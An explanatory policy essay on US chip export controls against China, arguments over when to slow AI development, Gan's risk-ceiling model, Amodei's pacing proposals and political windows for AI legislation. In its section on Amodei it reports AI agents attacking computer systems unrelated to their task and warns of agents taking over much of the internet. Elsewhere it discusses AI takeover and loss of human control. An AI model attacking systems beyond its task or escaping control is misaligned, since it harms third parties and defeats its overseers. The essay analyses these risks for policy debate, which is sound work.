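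Also on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). More than four years after the October 2022 rule, Congress was still trying to find out how well it had worked. McGuire notes that senators pressed Huang on how many chips had gone missing and didn't get an answer.

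### How the chokepoint wears out

Buyers that expect a ban buy early. CSIS found that the largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers all increased their sales to China as the controls tightened, and thinks the most likely explanation is stockpiling by Chinese factories. The United States had said it would update the controls every year, so customers knew when to buy ahead. By July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM International expected lower sales to China because factories there had bought more equipment than they could absorb.

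Chips in a stockpile become less useful as models grow. If a developer's need for computing power doubles every $d$ months, a stock of chips that covers all of it today will cover only a share

$$2^{-t/d}$$

after $t$ months. Rasser and Wolf cite a trend in which the computing used for the largest training runs doubled about every 10 months. At that rate, the stock would cover a quarter of the need after 20 months and a sixteenth after 40. Lithography machines keep their value much longer, because a factory can use them to make new chips for many years. A month's delay in restricting tools therefore tends to cost more than a month's delay in restricting chips.

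Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press reports covering chips with the computing power of almost 300,000 H100s. Some of these chips may never have reached China, and many other shipments probably escaped notice. If half of the alleged chips arrived, and those make up a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is equivalent to 600,000 H100s. If they make up a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they make up 80%, it is about 190,000.

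Epoch AI's full model also uses evidence from dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The yearly amount roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because smugglers moved to newer, more powerful chips. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), another American think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 169,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

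The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, suggests how smugglers may adapt to a new rule. In October 2023, BIS banned sales of advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Three weeks later, according to McGuire, a newly formed Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed, which had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Megaspeed then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia later located about 86,000. Investigators have not yet established where the rest went.

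Chinese factories also get around the ban on EUV machines by using older machines to make several exposures per layer. Suppose that each exposure succeeds 99.5% of the time, and that a chip has 20 layers with very fine patterns. With one exposure per layer, about 90% of the chips work ($0.995^{20}$). With four, 67% do ($0.995^{80}$), and the exposures take four times as long. Congress wants to stop sales of the older machines because of this workaround.

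Another workaround is to have a foreign factory make the chips. *Escape Velocity*, a study of Chinese chipmaking by the consultancy Futurum, lists both SMIC and TSMC as manufacturers of the processor in Huawei's Ascend 910C. The November 2026 rule restored restrictions intended to stop Chinese shell companies from ordering AI chips from TSMC and Samsung.

Measures differ on how far Chinese products have replaced foreign ones. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. CSIS's 2026 study *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that Chinese companies would supply half of the market this year. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, by Futurum's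 count.

Domestic chipmakers' market share can rise even if a country ends up with fewer chips. Suppose Chinese companies buy 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones a year. If controls cut the foreign supply to 20 and domestic production doubles to 20, the domestic share rises from 10% to 50% while the total falls from 100 to 40.

Estimates of production show a much larger gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate of 1–2% of the output of all American companies. Huawei's best chip is about half as powerful as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Futurum is more optimistic and expects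 Chinese processors to stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028.

China has made faster progress with chipmaking tools. Domestic companies supplied about 10–15% of the Chinese market before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to the 2026 CSIS study. The study counts this as beating an official target of 30% for 2025, but China may have missed that target. The 2015 roadmap quoted in the earlier CSIS study set it for tools to make 20–14 nanometre chips, and most of the recent gains probably come from tools for older chips.

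The 2015 roadmap also called for China to produce its own EUV machines by 2030. Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype with parts from older ASML machines. When Reuters reported on it in December 2025, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Chinese officials were aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

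Customers can also redesign their products or factories to avoid a supplier. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory chip maker, began removing American equipment from its production lines in 2019, and more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked full-time on the effort. Huawei is trying to eliminate foreign chips from its products, and the Chinese government has reportedly told telecoms operators to remove foreign chips by 2027. A factory that has spent years adapting its processes to another supplier's machines has little reason to switch back if the United States lifts a restriction.

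### Whether controls hasten their own end

The 2026 CSIS study argues that the controls got Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and tools, which decades of Chinese industrial policy had failed to do. The companies had resisted Beijing's pressure because foreign products were better, but the controls gave them their own reason to switch, since a foreign supplier might have to stop selling to them at any time. Domestic toolmakers then had more customers, which brought them more revenue and more chances to improve their machines.

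Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a different case against relying on chips as a permanent chokepoint. Developers can get more out of the chips they have through better algorithms, as DeepSeek did, so hardware controls restrain them less over time. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues, however, that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power because researchers have to run experiments. Both effects are plausible, since a chip shortage gives developers a reason to find more efficient algorithms but also limits the experiments they can run to find them.

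Those who deny that controls backfire point out that China was seeking self-sufficiency long before 2018. A government plan called for it in 2006, and since 2014 China has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on its chip industry. The earlier CSIS study cites solar panels, which China came to dominate, and electric cars, where it made rapid progress. The United States applied no export controls to either, and in some cases American companies helped Chinese suppliers improve, so selling freely to China doesn't reliably keep it dependent.

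In the same study, research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast after 2015, but its growth slowed somewhat after 2021 instead of jumping when the broad controls arrived. CSIS suggests that the controls of 2018–2020 made Chinese companies want domestic tools without making it much harder for toolmakers to get foreign parts and advice. The 2022 rule did make that harder. CSIS calls this only one plausible reading, since stockpiling of foreign tools could also have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones.

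After that study, domestic tools jumped to 35% of the market, which strengthens the case that controls speed up substitution. But the jump was largely in equipment for older chips, and American companies could still sell most of that equipment to China. Chinese factories were switching suppliers partly because they feared a future ban. If fear of a ban drives substitution, a government can't prevent substitution simply by holding off on a ban.

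### Using the chokepoint or holding it in reserve

In 2022, some critics of the October rule wanted to save the controls for later. They argued that if each generation of AI needed far more computing power than the last, denying China chips would hurt it more in a few years. Rasser and Wolf replied that nobody could forecast the right moment to act, especially when China was hiding its progress, and that researchers might find ways to train models with less computing power.

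Events have partly supported the critics, because computing power matters much more to AI in 2026 than it did in 2022. But that doesn't show that the United States should have waited. A government that holds a control back lets its rival go on buying until the control begins. Let $M$ be the computing power from legally imported chips that the rival would still have at the critical moment, and $H_0$ the power of its domestic chips by then. If the government acts early instead, the rival has domestic chips with power $H_1$ and smuggled chips with power $S$. Holding back leaves the rival weaker only if

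$$(H_1 - H_0) + S > M$$

In words, the extra domestic production that the early control provokes, together with smuggling, has to exceed the legal imports it prevents.

The controls seem unlikely to have strengthened China overall so far. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate come to about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Even if the controls had caused all of Huawei's production, they would have strengthened China overall only if Chinese companies would otherwise have bought less than about 7% of Nvidia's output. In 2023, Nvidia said that China and other countries under the controls had been bringing in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. The comparison mixes different totals and leaves out smaller Chinese manufacturers, but the gap between 7% and 20–25% is wide.

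The margin could eventually disappear. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but China might have its own EUV machines and plenty of memory by 2035. The best time to use the chokepoint therefore depends on when takeoff begins. Controls that start now will probably still work when they matter most if takeoff begins before 2030. The argument for waiting is stronger if takeoff begins in the late 2030s, although controls held back until then might no longer work.

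The strongest recent call for using chip controls early comes from Anthropic, which argued in a May 2026 paper that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten the controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. It warned that this opportunity may not last long. Anthropic would gain commercially from these policies because it competes with Chinese developers and needs the same scarce chips.

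Independent figures support its premise that China is short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The size of the promised lead is more doubtful. The United States has had about seven times as much new computing power as China, but its AI lead is still only months. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and if that's right, stopping these would lengthen the lead. If efficient algorithms are the main reason, as Chatham House suggests, tighter controls would lengthen it by less. The November rule on rented chips will provide some evidence over the next year, unless developers move their work to data centres that regulators don't know about.

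### Why threats wear out

A government can try to avoid this choice by threatening a control without imposing it, but any threat credible enough to influence a rival will also lead it to prepare. A company that sees a 30% chance of a ban that would cost it $10 billion should be willing to spend up to $3 billion to avoid the loss, even if the ban never comes. YMTC began removing American equipment in 2019, when no significant US export control applied to it, so the United States was facing some of the drawbacks of a control without getting its benefit.

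The threat can also lose force on the American side. As companies earn more from sales to a rival, they have more reason to lobby against a ban, and the rival has time to develop countermeasures. By 2025, China could answer a restriction on one Nvidia chip by withholding rare earths, and the United States gave way within three months. The control on lithography also works only as long as the Dutch government takes part. Chatham House argues that Washington's frequent policy changes make it hard for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

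Lifting a control doesn't necessarily restore the dependence that made the threat of cutting off sales effective. The Institute for Progress describes a possible argument for selling China better chips, that they would take customers away from Huawei. But when the United States allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing banned the H20 and let in only enough H200s to ease a shortage, keeping much of the market for Chinese companies. China was able to train models on American chips while still working to replace them.

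Restrictions on services are easier to hold in reserve than restrictions on goods, because customers can't stockpile services. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, and Rasser and Wolf expected the ban on American technicians to have an outsized effect because it affected production lines that were already running. A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, but a seller can't recall chips already delivered to China. To keep some leverage for later, the United States could let Chinese developers rent a limited amount of computing power abroad while refusing to sell them the chips. The developers would still keep any models they had trained before a cut-off.

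## When to spend a lead on slowing down

Chip controls can help a country stay ahead in AI, but being ahead makes AI safer only if the country uses the extra time for safety work. A front-runner can slow down to do that work, but any lead it uses up this year won't be available next year. So people who agree that AI development should slow down still disagree about when to start.

### How a lead disappears unspent

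A front-runner that saves its lead for later may lose it to rivals. One way a rival can catch up is distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of the leader's model. This spares the rival much of the trial and error that went into the original. It may need only customer accounts, through which it can send the model a very large number of questions. A company can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but it then gives up the income from selling access.

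Keeping a model private doesn't protect it from theft. A rival that stole the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could be running it within days if it had enough chips. The front-runner would then have no lead until it trained something better. Methods can leak too, since a new training technique may take only a few pages to explain and an employee who changes jobs can remember it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that stolen algorithms can do harm even if the company that discovered them never builds a dangerous model.

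Lifland and colleagues say that American companies are far from secure against a hostile state. If so, and the United States races to build superhuman AI, China could get it almost immediately afterwards. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead at that point than racing would. They present this as a possibility and don't estimate how likely it is.

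The higher the risk of theft, the more useful a later slowdown has to be to justify waiting. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each month of stealing the front-runner's best model and ending the lead. The lead then has a 54% chance of surviving for a year, so a month of slowdown a year from now has to reduce the danger almost twice as much as a month now. If the monthly chance of theft is 2%, the later month has to reduce the danger about 1.3 times as much.

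### The case for slowing late

Those who would save the lead think that late months will easily pass this test, because safety researchers will then be able to study the models that matter instead of weaker predecessors, and use those models to speed up their own work. *Slowing AI*, a short online post about the period just before dangerous models arrive, adds that governments will probably be more aware of the risk by then, and that developers will know which system they have to make safe.

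The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people who work on a danger long before it arrives can't see what form it will take, so some of their work will be wasted. But he also thought that some kinds of work are more valuable early, such as training researchers and setting the direction of a field. A government that followed this advice might build its institutions now and save the slowdown for later.

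*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) is the best-known recent defence of slowing late. Bostrom recommends developing highly capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it in full ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects safety research to make moderate progress until such a system exists. Researchers could then test the real system in confinement and get its help, bringing a burst of progress he calls a "safety windfall". Progress might be fastest for weeks or months and stay fairly fast for about another year, until the easier problems ran out. In the model, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years under a wide range of assumptions. If the decision-maker can also control how fast AI develops before such a system exists, it is often best to speed up to reach the windfall sooner.

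Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its own lead for a pause. This requires no enforcement agency, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last too long or push the work into exempt military programmes. But a lead of a few months allows only a short pause.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom's conclusion depends on a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, people alive today would gain life expectancy on average as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years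 is about 40.

Waiting can improve on both options. Let $p_0$ be the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, $r$ the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In Bostrom's basic model, the wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

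or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a starting risk of 20%, the best choice is to launch at once if safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. If it removes 30% a year, the best wait is about three years, and if it removes 90%, about 15 months. Slow progress isn't worth waiting for while people are dying, and fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also thinks Bostrom misjudges what living people want, because most would refuse even a small chance of human extinction in return for a thousand-year life. Nobody has asked them, and Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk.

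Bostrom says the paper leaves future generations for later work and doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But leaving them out makes a large difference. If the aim is the survival of humanity, deaths from old age no longer count against waiting, and only other threats to the whole species count. If those threats add up to a 0.1% risk a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 30% a year, the best wait is about 12 years instead of three.

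### Four ways to slow down

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, also wanted most of the slowdown to come late. Their main concern, though, is existential risk rather than the lifespans of people alive today. Their August 2026 proposal, a response to an open letter from AI company employees, has four options.

| Option | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could prepare training data for use after the pause |
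| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the delay comes while AI is still relatively weak |
| Only older models may do AI research | Models must have finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Each company stays below a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors | Companies will put pressure on the assessors |

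The second option requires companies to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from work on capabilities. A company that secretly used its safety allocation to improve its models would pay for the work and then have to share the results with its competitors.

Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest option and work towards the risk limit, which they thought best if governments could run it well. The limit would let companies move faster when they could show that doing so was safe, and would slow them most near the end, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety research. They disagreed about whether strict pacing should start right away or only when AI can do all of a company's programming, but all wanted to try a milder version immediately.

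### The case for slowing now

By the end of November, members of the same group had lost confidence in the risk limit and wanted to act sooner. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover adds that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve the next model.

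*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies use to improve their models' capabilities. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a longer-lasting policy in place. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

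A halt may also get harder to enforce. Improving a frontier model today takes large teams of specialists, whom a government can find and question. If a later model can do their work, a few people with a copy of it could continue in secret. AI that can replace most skilled workers would be worth far more than today's models, so companies would lobby harder against a halt. But the same AI could put many people out of work and make a halt more popular.

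A leading company that intends to stop at the last moment will be strongly tempted to continue. It would certainly lose money by stopping, and perhaps its lead, whereas the disaster it is trying to prevent might never happen. People in that position may persuade themselves that the danger is small.

The promised help from stronger AI with safety research is uncertain too. It is easy to check whether a change makes a model faster or better at programming, but much harder to tell whether it makes the model trustworthy. AI tends to do best at work with results that are easy to check, so stronger models could speed up capability research more than safety research. A late pause would avoid this problem only if regulators could stop companies from also using the models for capability research.

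An early pause is wasteful if researchers have nothing useful to do with it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the 2023 proposals for a pause had this problem. The models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks current models are an excellent source of evidence about how AI goes wrong. If that's right, slowing down now would already bring some of the benefits of slowing down later, and the dispute is about how much larger those benefits will become.

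### Whether pausing uses up a limited stock

Some advocates of a late slowdown think the public and the government will tolerate only a few months of delay, so any months used now won't be available later, when they could do ten times as much good. A pause with no visible results could also make people less willing to try again, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause could backfire.

The reply is that one pause can make another easier. Many people withhold support for a halt because they think it is impossible, and a successful one would prove them wrong. It would also leave behind trained auditors and tested procedures. *Slowing AI* also argues that slowing down now mostly doesn't prevent slowing down later, except when a company spends its lead.

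Political support can grow with use, but a month of lead is gone once the front-runner has spent it. To use invented numbers, suppose a month of pausing late is worth ten times a month of pausing now, and there is a 30% chance of a six-month pause later. The later pause is then worth $0.3 \times 60 = 18$ months of pausing now. An extra three-month pause now adds 3. If the extra pause doesn't affect the length of the later one, it is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of the later pause by more than five percentage points, to below 25%.

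If the early pause instead uses up half of a six-month lead, only three months remain for the later one. The early pause then has to raise the chance of a later pause from 30% to 50% to break even, since $3 + 0.5 \times 30 = 18$. An early pause is therefore much easier to justify if rivals stop too, or if the front-runner can stop without losing its lead.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may postpone the launch again. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers an extremely long halt unlikely, because people are unlikely to forget a technology that would benefit them so much. Bostrom accepts that competition also makes an endless halt less likely, but a strict worldwide agreement would remove that competition.

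### A risk ceiling with a deadline

How much a slowdown helps depends on what people accomplish during it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes among the ability to restrain AI development, progress in making AI safe, and the ability to judge how dangerous AI is. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the first two interact in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In Gan's model, a regulator wants to promise that the danger will never exceed a fixed level and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't overtake. The regulator has to make both promises without knowing how well safety research works.

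The model covers the takeoff from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that surpasses top experts at almost everything. This takes 18 months without regulation and up to 30 months with a year's delay. The company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, with a maximum chance of about 5% per month for three leading companies together.

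Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the danger would have to halve about 5.8 times ($2^{5.8} \approx 57$). If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months in Gan's main scenario. The company would need about 17 months, which is within the 30-month limit.

But the company also has to develop its models. Gan's solution, "learn-then-replay", relies on the growth of computing power. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. It can then follow its original development schedule, exactly a year late, with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and use the other 87.5% for safety research.

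In the main scenario, learn-then-replay leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. It meets the ceiling as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as in that scenario. At 69%, it leaves an 8% risk, while full speed would leave more than 75%.

Customers would lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over five years. That figure understates the difficulty, because they would receive nothing for the first 30 months, and few companies could survive that without public money. Gan finds a plan with a smaller loss for a regulator that can rule out productivity lower than in the main scenario. The company would spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then serve customers during the rest of the takeoff. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value over five years, though about half of the services in the first two years, and the remaining risk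 would be 8%.

The ceiling alone would allow a total risk of 77% if the danger stayed there for all 30 months. The plan's total risk is much lower because the danger stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### If safety research is less productive

Gan's figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues chose an 18-month takeoff, a 75% risk and a fall to 40% under good regulation as an example. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would produce all of that reduction, and concludes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, a number nobody has measured. The main risk figure is high compared with other estimates that Gan cites, including medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers. A lower figure doesn't change the productivity that the plan needs, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

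What the regulator can promise depends on the lowest productivity that it can't rule out.

| Lowest productivity it can't rule out, relative to the main scenario | Can it promise both the ceiling and the deadline? |
|---|---|
| 100% | Yes, for 4.1% of five years' services |
| 69% | Yes, for 13% |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown |
| Below 57% | No |

The 57% comes from dividing 17 months by 30. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, meeting the ceiling takes at least 34 months even with all the computing power, so the regulator has to allow more risk or more delay. A version of the ceiling that slows development whenever the danger gets too high would use 25 months of lead at half the productivity and 52 at a quarter. No estimate of the American lead is close to that.

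If safety research achieves nothing, some slowdowns raise the risk of catastrophe. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which doesn't. A slower takeoff exposes people to dangerous models for longer. Without any benefit from safety research, limiting capability research to about 8% of computing power, with 25% for safety research and the rest for customers, would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points. Requiring companies to use older models for AI research would raise it by about 17 percentage points.

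Gan also compares early and late pauses. The benefit of one more month of pausing is approximately

$$mA - w$$

where $m$ is the protection that a month of research adds, $A$ the danger still to come, and $w$ the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month. At the start of the takeoff, $m$ is 0.086, $A$ is 1.39 and $w$ is only 0.002, so the benefit is large. It shrinks as the models become more dangerous and less of the danger lies ahead. After about 16 months, pausing for longer increases the risk.

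In the main scenario, the best time for a pause is therefore the beginning of the takeoff. Stronger models can make a later pause better by making research more productive, as Bostrom expects. But even if productivity triples during the takeoff, the beginning remains the best time, as long as early findings still apply to later models. If half of those findings also become obsolete, it is best to wait about nine months. A year-long pause that starts then lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for one that starts at the beginning.

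In these cases, pausing too early does little harm, while pausing too late can do a great deal. In the model, the second half of the takeoff's progress happens in its last three months. If a government ordered a halt at the halfway point and companies took three months to comply, the takeoff would already be over. This supports Westover's warning about brakes, but it doesn't show that a pause should begin in 2026, because the model starts only when AI can do all of a company's programming. The best time to pause could also be later if the safety windfall is much larger than a threefold rise in productivity.

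### Amodei's proposals

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons to slow down. First, AI progress had become much faster since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that more capable agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

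The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Within two days, leaders of some other large AI companies had supported the call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

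On November 30, Amodei added principles for a law. The law would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a release, or even training, if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

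Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by about six weeks. Lifland estimates how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, if kept throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

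The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research would continue during the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. All these estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

In Gan's main scenario, a four-month pause at the start of the takeoff would reduce the risk from 75% to about 63% if companies kept their usual share of safety research. Regulators would have to require more safety research, as well as more time, to get close to the 8% risk under learn-then-replay.

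Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. Over six more generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days. Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. Amodei is willing to adopt the longer wait only as a rule for everyone. A company that stops alone gives up its lead, and the danger falls only if its competitors also slow down or its safety research helps them.

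### The reply that China will not pause

The same difficulty arises between countries. If China doesn't slow down, an American slowdown could give China the lead. Leicht similarly argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) that halting AI progress and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht is more open to pacing, because a government could speed up again whenever it judged the risks manageable.

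Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He supports the three export-control measures in the annual defence bill for this reason. Lifland and colleagues add that China may slow down for its own safety and the United States can speed up again if China gets too close.

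That last plan requires knowing how close China is, and estimates of the lead differ by months. Suppose China needs 12 months to catch up with a halted United States. If American officials could be wrong by three months, and companies need two months to return to full speed, the United States can safely spend seven months of its lead. If China needs only eight months, the United States can safely spend three. A 60–90 day waiting period would use five months of the lead at the upper end of Lifland's estimate.

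How much China's refusal matters depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei hopes a year or two would make a large difference, and a domestic slowdown could provide part of that time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which no American lead can provide, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China still insisted on racing, Lifland would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind.

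## How political windows for AI laws open and close

A slowdown that binds every American company needs an act of Congress, and Congress can pass one only some of the time. The worked example assumed that the chance of passing a rule shrinks by 3% a month. Political scientists have studied what opens and closes windows for passing laws, and the record on AI since 2023 can be used to roughly check that figure.

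### When problems, proposals and politics meet

Kingdon described policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. An accident or a bad statistic draws attention to a problem. Specialists refine proposals for years, often with no particular problem in mind, and elections change who holds power. A major law becomes possible when all three come together. Some windows open on schedule, such as for the annual defence bill, while others open after an unexpected event.

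A window closes when legislators believe they have dealt with the problem, or when they try, fail and give up. It also closes when the event that opened it leaves the news, key people leave office, or nobody has a workable proposal ready.

The economist Anthony Downs explained in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) why public attention can fade while a problem remains. In what he called the issue-attention cycle, the public discovers a problem with alarm and expects a quick solution. People then learn what they would have to give up for a solution, lose interest and turn to something else. Downs expected this cycle when most people don't suffer from the problem, its causes also benefit many people, and it isn't exciting enough to hold the public's attention.

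AI fits this description only in part. Many people benefit from it, and so far few have suffered from its most serious risks, but it is not dull, and it directly affects jobs and electricity bills. Downs also noticed that agencies created during the enthusiastic phase often outlast it, so a law that Congress passes during a short window can have lasting effects.

### How long a shock keeps a window open

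In *After Disaster* (1997), political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. The table shows how long Congress took to act after several of them.

| Shock | What Congress did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| News of birth defects from thalidomide, July 1962 | Passed stricter drug-testing rules | 3 months |
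| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | Passed the Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Terrorist attacks of September 2001 | Passed the Patriot Act | 6 weeks |
| Enron bankruptcy, December 2001 | Passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts | 8 months |
| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, September 2008 | Passed the Dodd–Frank Act on banking | 22 months |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | Senate rejected wider background checks for gun buyers | 4 months |
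| Uvalde school shooting, May 2022 | Passed a gun safety law | 1 month |

Nearly all of these shocks produced a law, so the table can't show how often a shock opens a window. It does suggest that a window can stay open for one to two years when the damage is large and legislators agree they must act.

Without that agreement, the window can close much sooner. Gallup found that support for stricter gun laws rose to 58% after the Sandy Hook shooting and fell back to 49% within ten months. By then, a gun bill had already failed in the Senate, six votes short of the 60 it needed. Congress passed no major gun safety law for another nine years.

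### From ChatGPT to deregulation

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put AI on the agenda of both parties, but nobody had a bill that a majority would support. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" in 2023 to educate senators. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), by two advocates who objected at the time, argues that this secrecy wasted the opportunity because neither the press nor the public learned why legislation was needed. The forums led to a report that mostly recommended new funding. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite having supporters in both parties.

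Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation. Senators also held public hearings on AI that year, including one in May with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Lobbying also grew. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations lobbying on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024.

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report safety tests of the largest models. This was faster than passing a law but much easier to undo. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. By making AI safety look like a Democratic cause, the order may also have lost later bills some Republican votes.

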